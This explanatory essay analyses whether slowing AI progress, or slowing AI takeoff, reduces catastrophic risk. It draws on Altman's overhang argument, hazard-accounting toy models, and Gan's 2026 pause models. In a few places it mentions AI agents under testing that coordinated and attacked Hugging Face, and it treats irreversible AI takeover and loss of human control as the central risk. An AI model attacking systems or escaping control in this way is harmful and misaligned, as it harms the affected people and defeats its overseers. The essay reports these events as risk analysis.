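The quality of the models also affects how much people can learn by slowing down. Amodei argued in September 2026 that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people much. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

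Amodei mainly discusses AI as something to study, but the case for later months is even stronger if AI also does the research. A thousand human researchers do about 83 researcher-years of work in a month, while AI systems would do 50,000 in the same time on Greenblatt's figures.

Amodei probably overstates his case about 2023, though. Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, who used models of that period to study how a weak supervisor might train a stronger system. A pause would also have given governments time to prepare, which they could have done without good models to study.

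His reasoning also doesn't establish when to stop waiting. Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so someone could use the same argument every year to put off slowing down. The argument fails once AI can take over, because the models are then too dangerous to study by trial and error. The most valuable months therefore seem to come late in Carlsmith's window, when AI is most useful but still can't take control.

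Aiming for those months is risky because nobody knows exactly when that window will close. A developer that plans to slow down three months before the end will be too late if the end comes four months earlier than expected. A four-month mistake is about three quarters of the window in the 18-month takeoff but less than a quarter of it in the 60-month one.

Carlsmith thinks that if people can hold AI back only for a limited time, there is a good case for using that time inside the window. But he doubts that the time is limited in this way. Slowing down earlier could make it easier to slow down again later, because companies and governments would have practised working together and built some of the necessary systems. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races ahead and promises to stop just before disaster.

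## Does moving faster now make takeoff slower later?

If a month late in takeoff is worth more than a month beforehand, it might make sense to hurry now to gain more of those later months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in February 2023. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination. He thought coordination would be easier if AGI came soon, and that takeoff would probably be slower because there would be less unused computing power for AI to expand into. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

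But in the same essay, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models.

### Three premises

Later in 2023, two writers on LessWrong made the strongest case for the argument they could. They didn't work at OpenAI and weren't fully convinced. Their first premise is that a slow takeoff without big jumps is safer than a fast one. The second is that such a takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon. The third is that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems, regulators tend to respond to what already exists, and people adapt to AI by living with it.

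The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The two writers conceded that a slow takeoff that starts late would be even better, since people would have as much time during takeoff and more time before it. Hurrying therefore makes sense only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely.

The two writers gave two kinds of reason to think that moving faster now makes takeoff slower later. The first was that an agreement could become harder to reach. In 2023 the few leading developers were all Western, most said they took the dangers seriously, and they needed so many chips that they were easy to identify. More companies, more Chinese competition or cheaper training could change that. The second was overhang, which the writers expected to grow. They concluded that a leading developer might make the world safer by using all the computing power it could get, even if this brought AGI closer.

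### What a halt does to chips

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as how much more capable leading developers could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computing power for training. If the available computing power doubles every six months, a developer that pauses for a year while chips accumulate can resume with four times as much.

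Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous at 16 times today's training compute, and that developers otherwise use everything available.

| | Computing power when training resumes | Dangerous level reached after | Time with models stronger than today's before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | – | 24 months | 24 months |
| One-year halt, chips accumulate | 4 times today's | 24 months | 12 months |
| One-year halt, chip growth stops too | Same as today's | 36 months | 24 months |

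In the second case, the halt doesn't delay the dangerous level. It only removes a year in which people could have studied the models in between. If the supply of chips also stops growing, the halt delays everything by a year and later progress is no faster.

But these figures assume that capability depends only on computing power and that developers can use a fourfold increase at once. AI Impacts considers two simple models, one in which developers catch up fully after a halt and one in which they resume at the old rate, and expects the truth to lie between the two. Developers learn from each training run how to do a bigger one, and new models bring in revenue, investors and staff. A halt would interrupt all of this. A sudden jump also requires a sudden end to the halt, or someone who evades it. If a government raised the permitted size of training runs gradually, developers would use the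 accumulated chips gradually too.

Stopping chip growth wouldn't remove the whole overhang, because researchers could still look for more efficient methods during a ban on large training runs. If better methods double what each chip can achieve over the year, the developer resumes with the equivalent of twice today's computing power in the third case and eight times in the second.

Estimates of the likely rebound vary a lot. One reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculated that a given sum would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. The calculation assumed three new generations of Nvidia graphics chips in that time, each four times better than the last. But the fourfold figure comes from comparing two generations released about two years apart, and at that pace three years would bring an eightfold gain.

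*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no clear historical cases. This is only weak evidence against a rebound, because few technologies have stopped advancing for years and then resumed while their main input kept getting cheaper.

### The break-even point

Let *L* be the number of months that hurrying removes before takeoff, *G* the number it adds during takeoff, and *w*, as before, the value of a month during takeoff relative to one beforehand. Hurrying is worthwhile if *w* × *G* is greater than *L*. For example, hurrying must add more than half as many months as it removes if months during takeoff are worth twice as much, and more than a tenth as many if they are worth ten times as much.

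In 2023, Christiano thought that making AI a year better now might bring the final stages forward by only half a year, because training people, building products and expanding the chip supply also take time. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later. The trade would break even if later years were twice as valuable as years now.

He also thought that most of the safety community's work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe. Moving faster now therefore seems worthwhile if it adds time close to the catastrophe, but some of the time it adds may come earlier. Christiano thought faster progress had probably been good on balance until about the time of GPT-3, in 2020, and probably bad since then. He acknowledged that he might later change his mind about 2023.

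A researcher who had compared past advances in AI and other technologies replied that a big advance didn't seem to slow the progress that followed. If that is right, *G* is close to zero and hurrying loses time, whatever *w* is. The work was preliminary and used a small dataset, but it tested the step that Christiano had called a really strong bet.

The formula also leaves out how an early demonstration changes other people's plans. According to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, using up an overhang early is clearly good only if someone will almost certainly use it up anyway and doing so doesn't lead to more spending or new insights.

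### Can a company choose a slow takeoff?

Readers of the 2023 reconstruction objected that a company can bring AI forward but can't choose how fast takeoff will be, because that depends mostly on the technology. One of them defended hurrying as a bet. The reader guessed that hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to 0 if the technology makes takeoff fast and alignment is hard, but raises it from 5 percent to 50 if overhang matters a lot and alignment is merely tricky. If the two cases are equally likely, hurrying raises the overall chance from 3 percent to 25.

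On these numbers, hurrying is the better choice even if there is only a 3 percent chance that we are in the second world. But that result depends almost entirely on the assumed increase from 5 to 50 percent, for which the reader gave no evidence.

Whether moving faster now slows takeoff later depends on what a company speeds up. In a discussion of Altman's later plans, one commenter imagined everyone on Earth hibernating for 20 years and then carrying on where they left off. AGI would come 20 years later, but takeoff would be no faster or slower. If instead a century of progress happened overnight, AGI would come much sooner and takeoff would last a day. So bringing AI forward slows takeoff only if some bottleneck still holds AI back and hurrying doesn't remove it. For Altman in 2023, that bottleneck was chips.

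*Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, written a year later in February 2024, discusses a report that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips, which would widen the overhang. Even 1 percent of that would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. A commenter on the post quotes Mowshowitz, who thought the plan invalidated OpenAI's whole justification for its strategy, because it is inconsistent to cite overhang as a reason to hurry while multiplying investment in hardware.

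One of Altman's defenders in the comments on the post, an engineer who worked on AI chips, distinguished a stockpile from a steady supply. If companies put each new batch of chips to work immediately, they see what goes wrong as their systems grow, whereas idle chips could all become available to a dangerous AI at once. This is a fair reason to prefer chips in use to idle ones, but not to build more chips. A larger supply still lets a company that has just built AGI run more copies of it.

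If AGI arrives very soon, before developers have bought all the computing power they can afford, they will still be able to buy much more during takeoff. An early arrival avoids the overhang that builds up during a halt but may leave this other overhang in place.

### Late but fast

Another LessWrong writer asked in 2023 whether short timelines are actually bad. The writer tentatively agreed with Altman about the safest combination and leaned towards thinking the founding of OpenAI had been good, but thought takeoff had already begun and so wanted to slow progress from then on. The writer argued that models like GPT-3 were already good enough for useful experiments, and that much safety research has to be done one result at a time. The number of safety researchers was also growing by an estimated 28 percent a year, a rate that would bring nearly twelve times as many in ten years.

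One reply chose the opposite combination, long timelines with a fast takeoff. Its writer mainly feared that nobody would solve the technical problem in time and that competition would push companies to release unsafe models. Long timelines help with the technical problem. A slow takeoff does too, because developers can learn from their mistakes, but it also gives competitors longer to race, which increases the pressure to release unsafe models.

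Another commenter answered that a slow takeoff also brings warning shots, which could lead to better rules and less pressure to rush. The writer of the earlier reply agreed but expected the extra competition to matter more, without explaining why. They also agreed that slowing AI just before it becomes very dangerous is much better than slowing it earlier.

Preferring a late but fast takeoff means betting on theory, much as Bostrom's approach did in 2014. The bet suits someone who thinks research before takeoff is nearly as productive as research during it, a view closer to Wentworth's than to Altman's.

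The second premise may also be backwards. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that takeoff will probably be slower if AI comes later. If each improvement in AI is hard and expensive, both AGI and the step from AGI to superintelligence take longer. People are also likely to automate the quickest feedback loop, improving software, before the slower ones of designing and manufacturing better chips.

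This doesn't directly refute Altman, because Forethought compares worlds in which AI turns out to be easy or hard to build, while Altman was talking about the effect of hurrying in the actual world. Learning that AGI is 20 years away would be a good reason to expect a slow takeoff, but banning AI research for 20 years wouldn't necessarily produce one.

### Speed up, then slow down

MacAskill combined the two ideas in 2025. He said he kept changing his mind about whether faster AI progress was good at that moment, but leaned towards thinking it mildly good. He thought that if the intelligence explosion started earlier, it would take longer, society would start paying attention sooner, and AI couldn't improve itself as far through software alone because the world would have fewer chips. He still wanted to slow the explosion itself, and thought that how it happens matters much more than when.

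He took the idea to its limit by imagining that researchers had discovered how to write human-level AI software at the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 meeting that founded the field. He thinks this would have been good, because progress would have had to wait for people to build computers, which is slower and easier to control than improving software. One critic replied that the explosion would have begun slowly but sped up before anyone had considered alignment, and that humanity might have lost control gradually within a few decades.

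MacAskill's view depends on whether AI can be slowed down later. Somebody who speeds AI up in 2025 and then can't slow it down in 2028 has given up some preparation and may gain little.

### How the forecast has held up

If Altman's argument was right, hurrying would leave the world with few spare chips, make it easier for the leading companies to coordinate, and slow progress as AI approached the dangerous stages. As of late 2026, some of these predictions have held up much better than others.

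Spare chips are scarce. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how an enormous overhang was used up in the years after ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT's release, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity had grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, but demand was growing even faster, and rents for four-year-old chips were rising. In March, leading developers told Albergotti that they feared they had bought too little computing power (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026).

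Growth in the supply of computing power has also slowed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may slow further because bigger projects take longer to build. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in project size adds about a year to the build time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from around 2030 to 2035.

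This partly supports Altman, because a company that wants to grow tenfold now has to wait for factories and power stations. But the sixfold surge followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, so hurrying also seems to have created much of the computing power available for a takeoff. The leading labs also still have some room to grow without waiting for construction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that most of the world's AI computing power is used by others, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb much more of it.

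Coordination has gone worse than Altman hoped. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index of AI capabilities for about a year after March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Companies with such short leads have less time to spare for safety. The chief executives signed voluntary standards in September 2026, but only after the attack on Hugging Face, and the standards don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

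The United States has kept its lead over China, consistent with the argument's assumption that it would if AI came soon. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Export controls are part of the reason. An agreement among a few American companies therefore remains possible, but in the reconstruction their small number was supposed to make one likely.

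AI is improving faster than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, shows a similar acceleration. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that this length doubles about every three and a half months for recent models, compared with every seven months before.

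The acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. So a shortage of chips didn't stop new methods from speeding AI up. Progress might have been even faster if the same methods had arrived later, when many chips sat idle, but we can't test this. Takeoff in the strict sense may also not have started yet. But forecasters expect it to last roughly one to two years, which is too short to count as the slow takeoff that was supposed to justify moving faster.

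The break-even condition also gets harder to meet as takeoff approaches. AI is already speeding up research, and forecasters expect it to replace human AI researchers in 2027, so a month lost now is worth nearly as much as a month during takeoff (*w* is close to 1). Hurrying would have to add about a month later for every month it removed now, twice what Christiano thought plausible in 2023.

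## How can the risks of different speeds be added up?

Extra months of takeoff allow more safety research, but they also mean more time living with dangerous AI. To compare these effects, we have to measure both in the same unit, usually hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. If the hazards of all the months add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a total of 0.68 means a probability of about 49 percent.

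### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, comes from being in a vulnerable situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. Step risk comes from making a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and is present however long people wait beforehand.

Gan applies the distinction to takeoff. Each month that a given AI exists gives it more chances to act against its developers, which is state risk. Each advance brings a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet, which is step risk. Real incidents can be hard to classify. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, which suggests step risk, but they had also had weeks to find ways of working together, which suggests state risk.

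The total hazard of a takeoff is the number of months spent at each level of capability times the monthly hazard at that level, summed over all levels, plus the hazard of each advance. Here is an invented example with three levels.

| Level of capability | Hazard per month at this level | Hazard of advancing to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.008 | 0.15 |
| High | 0.018 | 0.25 |

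If AI spends six months at each level, the state hazard is 6 × (0.004 + 0.008 + 0.018) = 0.18. The three advances add a step hazard of 0.50, for a total of 0.68. If AI spends twelve months at each level, the state hazard doubles to 0.36 and the step hazard stays the same. The total rises to 0.86, which means a 58 percent chance of catastrophe.

How much the 18 extra months would raise the probability depends on the level at which they are spent. Spending them all at the low level would raise it to only 53 percent, while spending them all at the high level would raise it to 63 percent.

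When capability rises smoothly, the sums become integrals over the capability level *F*:

*H* = ∫ *h*(*F*) *t*′(*F*) d*F* + ∫ *k*(*F*) d*F*

Here *h*(*F*) is the monthly hazard at capability level *F*, *t*′(*F*) is the time AI takes to gain one unit of capability at that level, and *k*(*F*) is the hazard of gaining that unit. Speed appears only in the first integral, so if people learn nothing during takeoff, lengthening it can only add risk. The case for a slower takeoff therefore depends on the safety knowledge people gain in the extra time.

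### How much do people have to learn?

A toy model, made up for this reference rather than taken from the literature, gives a rough answer. Let *T* be the length of takeoff in months, *h* the average state hazard per month and *K* the total step hazard. Safety research removes a fraction *m* of the hazard each month. Then

*H*(*T*) = (*hT* + *K*) e^(−*mT*)

One more month adds *h* to the sum in brackets but removes a fraction *m* of the whole. The extra month lowers the risk if *m*(*hT* + *K*) is greater than *h*, so *m* must exceed *h*/(*hT* + *K*). With *h* = 0.01, *K* = 0.5 and *T* = 18, as in the example above, the threshold is 0.01/0.68, or about 1.5 percent a month.

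| Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe with no learning | With *m* = 1% a month | With *m* = 3% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 49% | 43% | 33% |
| 36 months | 58% | 45% | 25% |
| 60 months | 67% | 45% | 17% |
| 120 months | 82% | 40% | 5% |

At 1 percent a month, a takeoff of three or five years is slightly more dangerous than one of 18 months. A slower takeoff has to last more than about seven and a half years to be safer than the 18-month one. So a small slowdown can raise the risk even when a very large one would lower it, provided that research stays equally productive throughout.

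The formula favors slower takeoff because it counts knowledge gained in the last month as protecting people in the first. If knowledge instead protects only against later dangers, and the step hazard is spread evenly over takeoff, the threshold rises from 1.5 to about 3.2 percent a month.

Gan's version of the condition avoids this problem and shows when a pause helps most. A month's pause lowers the risk if the fraction of hazard it removes, multiplied by all the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard during the pause itself. Early in takeoff, the hazard during a month's pause might be 0.002 with 0.68 still ahead, so researchers would need to remove only 0.3 percent of the remaining hazard to offset it. Near the end, the hazard during the pause might be 0.02 with only 0.1 ahead, and they would need to remove 20 percent.

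This is a reason to doubt the claim, from the argument about AI-assisted research, that late months are the most valuable. On these numbers, researchers would have to learn nearly 70 times as fast near the end for a late pause to be worth as much as an early one. But an early pause is worth less if what people learn from weak systems doesn't apply to strong ones. Gan finds that a later pause can be better when research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades.

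### Agreeing on the risk isn't enough

Suppose a critic thinks every hazard in the toy model is ten times too high. With *h* = 0.001 and *K* = 0.05, the probability of catastrophe in an 18-month takeoff without learning falls from 49 percent to about 7 percent. But the threshold for *m* is still 1.5 percent a month, because dividing *h* and *K* by ten divides both the top and bottom of the fraction by ten. The critic and the pessimist should therefore agree on whether lengthening takeoff reduces the risk, although they may disagree on how much effort that is worth.

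People who agree on the total can also disagree about speed. If *h* is 0.03 and *K* is 0.14, the total over 18 months is again 0.68, but the threshold is 4.4 percent. More of the danger now comes from waiting, so research has to achieve more to offset it.

Dividing the top and bottom of the threshold by *h* gives 1/(*T* + *K*/*h*). The ratio *K*/*h* is the number of months of waiting that would be as dangerous as all the advances together. It is 50 months in the original example and less than five in the second. Someone's estimates of *K*/*h* and *m* are more useful than their overall probability of doom for working out whether they should prefer a slower takeoff.

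### Learning from time and learning from new systems

The toy model assumes that knowledge comes from the passing of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call this learning by waiting and distinguish it from learning by doing, in which people learn about a technology by building or using more of it. If people learned only by doing, slowing down would achieve nothing. If researchers learn enough from the same series of models to remove 30 percent of the hazard, whether the series takes 18 months or 60, the total is 0.48 in the shorter takeoff and 0.77 in the longer one.

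Waiting can also help without making the technology any safer, because people may learn whether to go ahead at all. Suppose a system has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and scaling it up gains 20 if it is safe and loses 100 if it isn't. Scaling up at once is worth −16 on average, and never scaling up is worth 0. If a year's delay reduces the gain to 18 but reveals whether the system is safe, people can scale up only if it is, which is worth 12.6 on average. The toy model leaves out this benefit because its takeoff always runs to the end.

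Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who faces a firm that may know more than the regulator and may bear too little of the harm or capture too much of the gain. The firm can't reverse anything it has scaled up. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The limit caps how far the firm may have scaled up by each date, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in.

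Roughly, a firm keener than society to go ahead will stay below the cap only if it has learned of a reason for caution, and society then benefits from its restraint. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only rule that both offers the same guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. The result still holds in an extension where extra time also allows people to reduce the harm.

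The proof supports a particular kind of rule, but it doesn't show that the cap should be low. If evidence of safety arrives quickly, the best cap may rise quickly too. The model also has only one firm, so no rival can race ahead outside the cap.

### Can going faster reduce the total?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the same accounting to all technology over the whole future and usually favour speeding up. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, so it lowers the total risk unless catastrophe is certain anyway. Stopping growth permanently while any hazard remains makes catastrophe certain, because the risk keeps accumulating. Even at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is only 37 percent over a thousand years and almost zero over ten thousand.

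They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In one numerical example, skipping ahead ten years raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 percent to 65.7 percent.

These results depend on where safety comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. The divisor represents policies and tools that improve with time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

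Defenders of slower takeoff usually have something like the counterexample in mind, since laws and long experiments take time even when technology moves fast. The argument about wealth seems weak over such a short period. It depends on policymakers striking the best balance between safety and consumption, and the slow progress of the EU's AI Act is a reason to doubt that they do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that bad enough policy can reverse their conclusion.

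They also question whether step risk is independent of speed. In their model, the step hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies this hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of months, so it multiplies total step risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If several new systems are more dangerous together than one after another, ζ is above 1 and going faster adds step risk.

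That would be a reason to slow down even if people learned nothing. If ζ is 2, the toy model without learning becomes *H* = 0.01*T* + 9/*T*. The total falls from 0.68 at 18 months to 0.60 at 30, then rises to 0.75 at 60. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a later version of the paper, makes the same point in general terms in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). When step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, the safest rate of growth can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

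### Other dangers and other people's interests

Multiplying all AI hazards by the same number doesn't change the toy model's answer, but only because the model includes nothing except AI hazards. If delay also has downsides that don't come from AI, the answer depends on the level of AI risk too.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the risk from AI with other risks that a superintelligence might prevent. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He takes his estimates of the other risks from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Natural disasters add about 0.0001 percentage points of existential risk a year, and nuclear war adds about 0.001. Engineered pandemics, the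 largest of the other risks he lists, add about a 1 in 30 chance this century, or roughly 0.03 points a year.

On these figures, a year's delay removes about 30 times as much risk as engineered pandemics add. But McAleese treats superintelligence as a single step and asks when it should arrive. A year of delay before AI becomes dangerous doesn't carry the state risk that a year of takeoff would, so the calculation supports later AI better than it supports slower takeoff.

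Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom (2026) summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns this comparison into a rule for deployment: people should wait as long as another year raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose the risk of launching superintelligence falls by a tenth of its value each year, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the launch risk reaches about 1 percent, because another year would then raise the chance of success only from 99 to 99.1 percent, a gain about equal to the risk of waiting.

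Bostrom's own model counts only the interests of people alive today, and he leaves future generations for later work. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone were above 97 percent.

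When people can also wait for a safer launch, the answer is less extreme but still far from Binder's. People with an average of 40 years left have about a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. If the launch risk again falls by a tenth each year, and people value all years of life equally, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, instead of 1 percent. This threshold is about 65 percent for someone with five years to live and about 13 percent for someone with sixty. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and adds that people whose present lives are bad also have more reason to want an early launch.

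Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept much less risk. This disagreement is about how much future generations matter, not about AI, so no discovery about safety research would settle it.

Bostrom also lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects moderate progress before AGI exists, then very fast progress for weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. For many of the values he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the toy model, this would mean adding months only until *m* fell below the threshold.

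But in this model, the risk of an AI catastrophe comes at launch. The Hugging Face attack happened before any launch, so a pause with a finished AGI in the laboratory could be much more dangerous than Bostrom's basic calculation implies. He does warn that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Where the four charges enter

The toy model can include the four objections to slower takeoff. The sizes in the table are invented, and each row changes only one thing in the original example, where research had to remove about 1.5 percent of the hazard a month.

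| Charge | Change to the toy model | Monthly learning needed at 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI matters earlier | Each month added to takeoff removes a month of earlier preparation, which would have cut the hazard by 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Dangerous AI spreads | One developer at the start, another every nine months, each adding the same state hazard | 3.5% |
| People get used to rising risk | *m* falls as takeoff goes on | 1.5%, but people learn less each month |
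| Humans lose influence gradually | A separate hazard of 0.2% a month that safety research doesn't reduce | 1.9% |

Gan leaves out the loss of earlier preparation because his model begins at the start of takeoff. Bostrom comes closest to including it, since his model has separate rates of safety progress for the periods before and after AGI and allows people to shorten the first period and lengthen the second.

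The spread of dangerous AI makes the largest difference in the table, yet these models mostly leave it out. Gan models a rival only as a limit on how long the leader can delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard depends on how advanced technology is and how fast it grows, so it doesn't rise when more people acquire the same technology. In one version of Bostrom's model, the death rate doubles once AGI becomes possible, for instance because more people can make biological weapons. This shortens the best pause only modestly, but his calculation doesn't add a risk of AI takeover for each new developer.

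None of these models includes the possibility that people become less careful as they get used to danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, policymakers become more careful as they get richer. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator tightens the limit whenever the evidence warrants it. Bostrom adds safety tests to his model and finds that they help, but notes that their value depends on whether decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

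Gradual loss of influence is the hardest objection to include in these models. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow a harmful technology to do damage in every period, which could represent gradual loss, though they don't discuss this use. Gan defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control that either happens in a given month or doesn't. If people handed over one decision after another without such an event, the takeoff would count as safe in his model.

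## What do models with numbers find?

The toy model shows what the answer depends on, but its numbers are invented. In October and November 2026, Gan published four papers that share a fuller model of takeoff, whose main numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

### Where the numbers come from

In the worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, three companies share the frontier, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent. A "safety-case regime" reduces that chance to about 40 percent. Under it, companies must show independent assessors that their AI is safe enough, and the government caps the risk each company may run, for example at 1 percent a month. The project also estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

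The project seems to have taken the pace of progress from its own forecasting model. One reader quotes a passage in which the baseline uses "Daniel's or Eli's median parameters", meaning Kokotajlo's or Lifland's. Gan reports that the project's published medians for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, and its 90th percentiles from under four years to more than fifteen. So 18 months is at the slow end of the median forecasts, but much longer takeoffs are possible.

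The two risk figures are judgments, and the proposals they accompany came out of less than a week of brainstorming. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the example cap. Three companies each running at the cap of 1 percent a month would reach a total risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. If takeoff lasted longer, they would have to stay below the cap for much of the time to keep the total at 40 percent.

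### How Gan's model works

Gan's model covers the period from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, which matches top experts. A company's computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does. A company moving at full speed devotes half of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.

Capability research speeds up with the square root of its computing power and with the ability of the AI assisting it. Over 18 months, computing power grows eightfold, which makes research 2.8 times as fast. Better AI multiplies that speed by ten, so research ends up 28 times as fast as at the start. The AI therefore crosses the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

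The monthly hazard is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the level of capability, *h* is the state hazard at that level, *k* is the step hazard of each unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves every later hazard. With the usual 5 percent of computing power, safety research adds 0.086 to *S* each month, and each month's addition lowers every later hazard by 8.3 percent.

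Gan assumes that half of the full-speed danger is state hazard and that three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range. Under these assumptions, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, even with the usual safety research. A month at the final rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

### When a month of delay pays

According to Gan's condition for a useful pause, a month's delay lowers the total hazard by about *m* × *A* − *w*, where *m* is the knowledge gained in the month, *A* is all the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of staying with the current AI. At the start of takeoff, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It shrinks from then on, and eventually a delay raises the total hazard.

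| Safety research during the pause | Speed of learning | Hazard saved by a month at the start | Delay turns harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its usual 5 percent of computing power | Usual | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Also gets the computing power from capability research | 2.16 times | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |
| Gets none, because all computing power serves customers | Half | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |

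Learning continues in the last row because Gan assumes that half of it needs no dedicated computing power. Companies learn some things just by studying the models they have already released.

In one model, a company that pauses capability research for a year at the start and moves that computing power to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The company then follows its original path a year late. Because its total computing power has quadrupled by then, it needs only an eighth of the total for capability research instead of half.

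The best time to start a pause moves later, to around month 9, if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end of takeoff and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then. Higher productivity alone doesn't change the best start, and fading knowledge alone moves it only to month 2.

This somewhat supports saving delay for later, when researchers have better models to study. But even when both conditions hold, pausing at month 9 leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once. Pausing too early loses little in this model, while pausing in the last few weeks makes things worse.

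Some protection doesn't require a slower takeoff. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research, which leaves the pace of capability research unchanged. With a limit on customers' losses and most of the extra safety research done early, this cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent. Under the same limit, the best rule that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more. The pause lowers it further, partly because customers give up more, since every improvement reaches them a year late.

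### What a regulator could promise

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a delay of no more than a year at any level of capability. The cap in the scenario is about 1.6 percent a month for each of the three companies.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final AI would be 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17 months, which is within the 30 months allowed for the takeoff. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the cap and the 30-month limit.

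Gan found a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. Under it, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path and puts all its spare computing power into safety. At that productivity the risk is 8 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months. Nobody knows whether any policy would keep both if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent.

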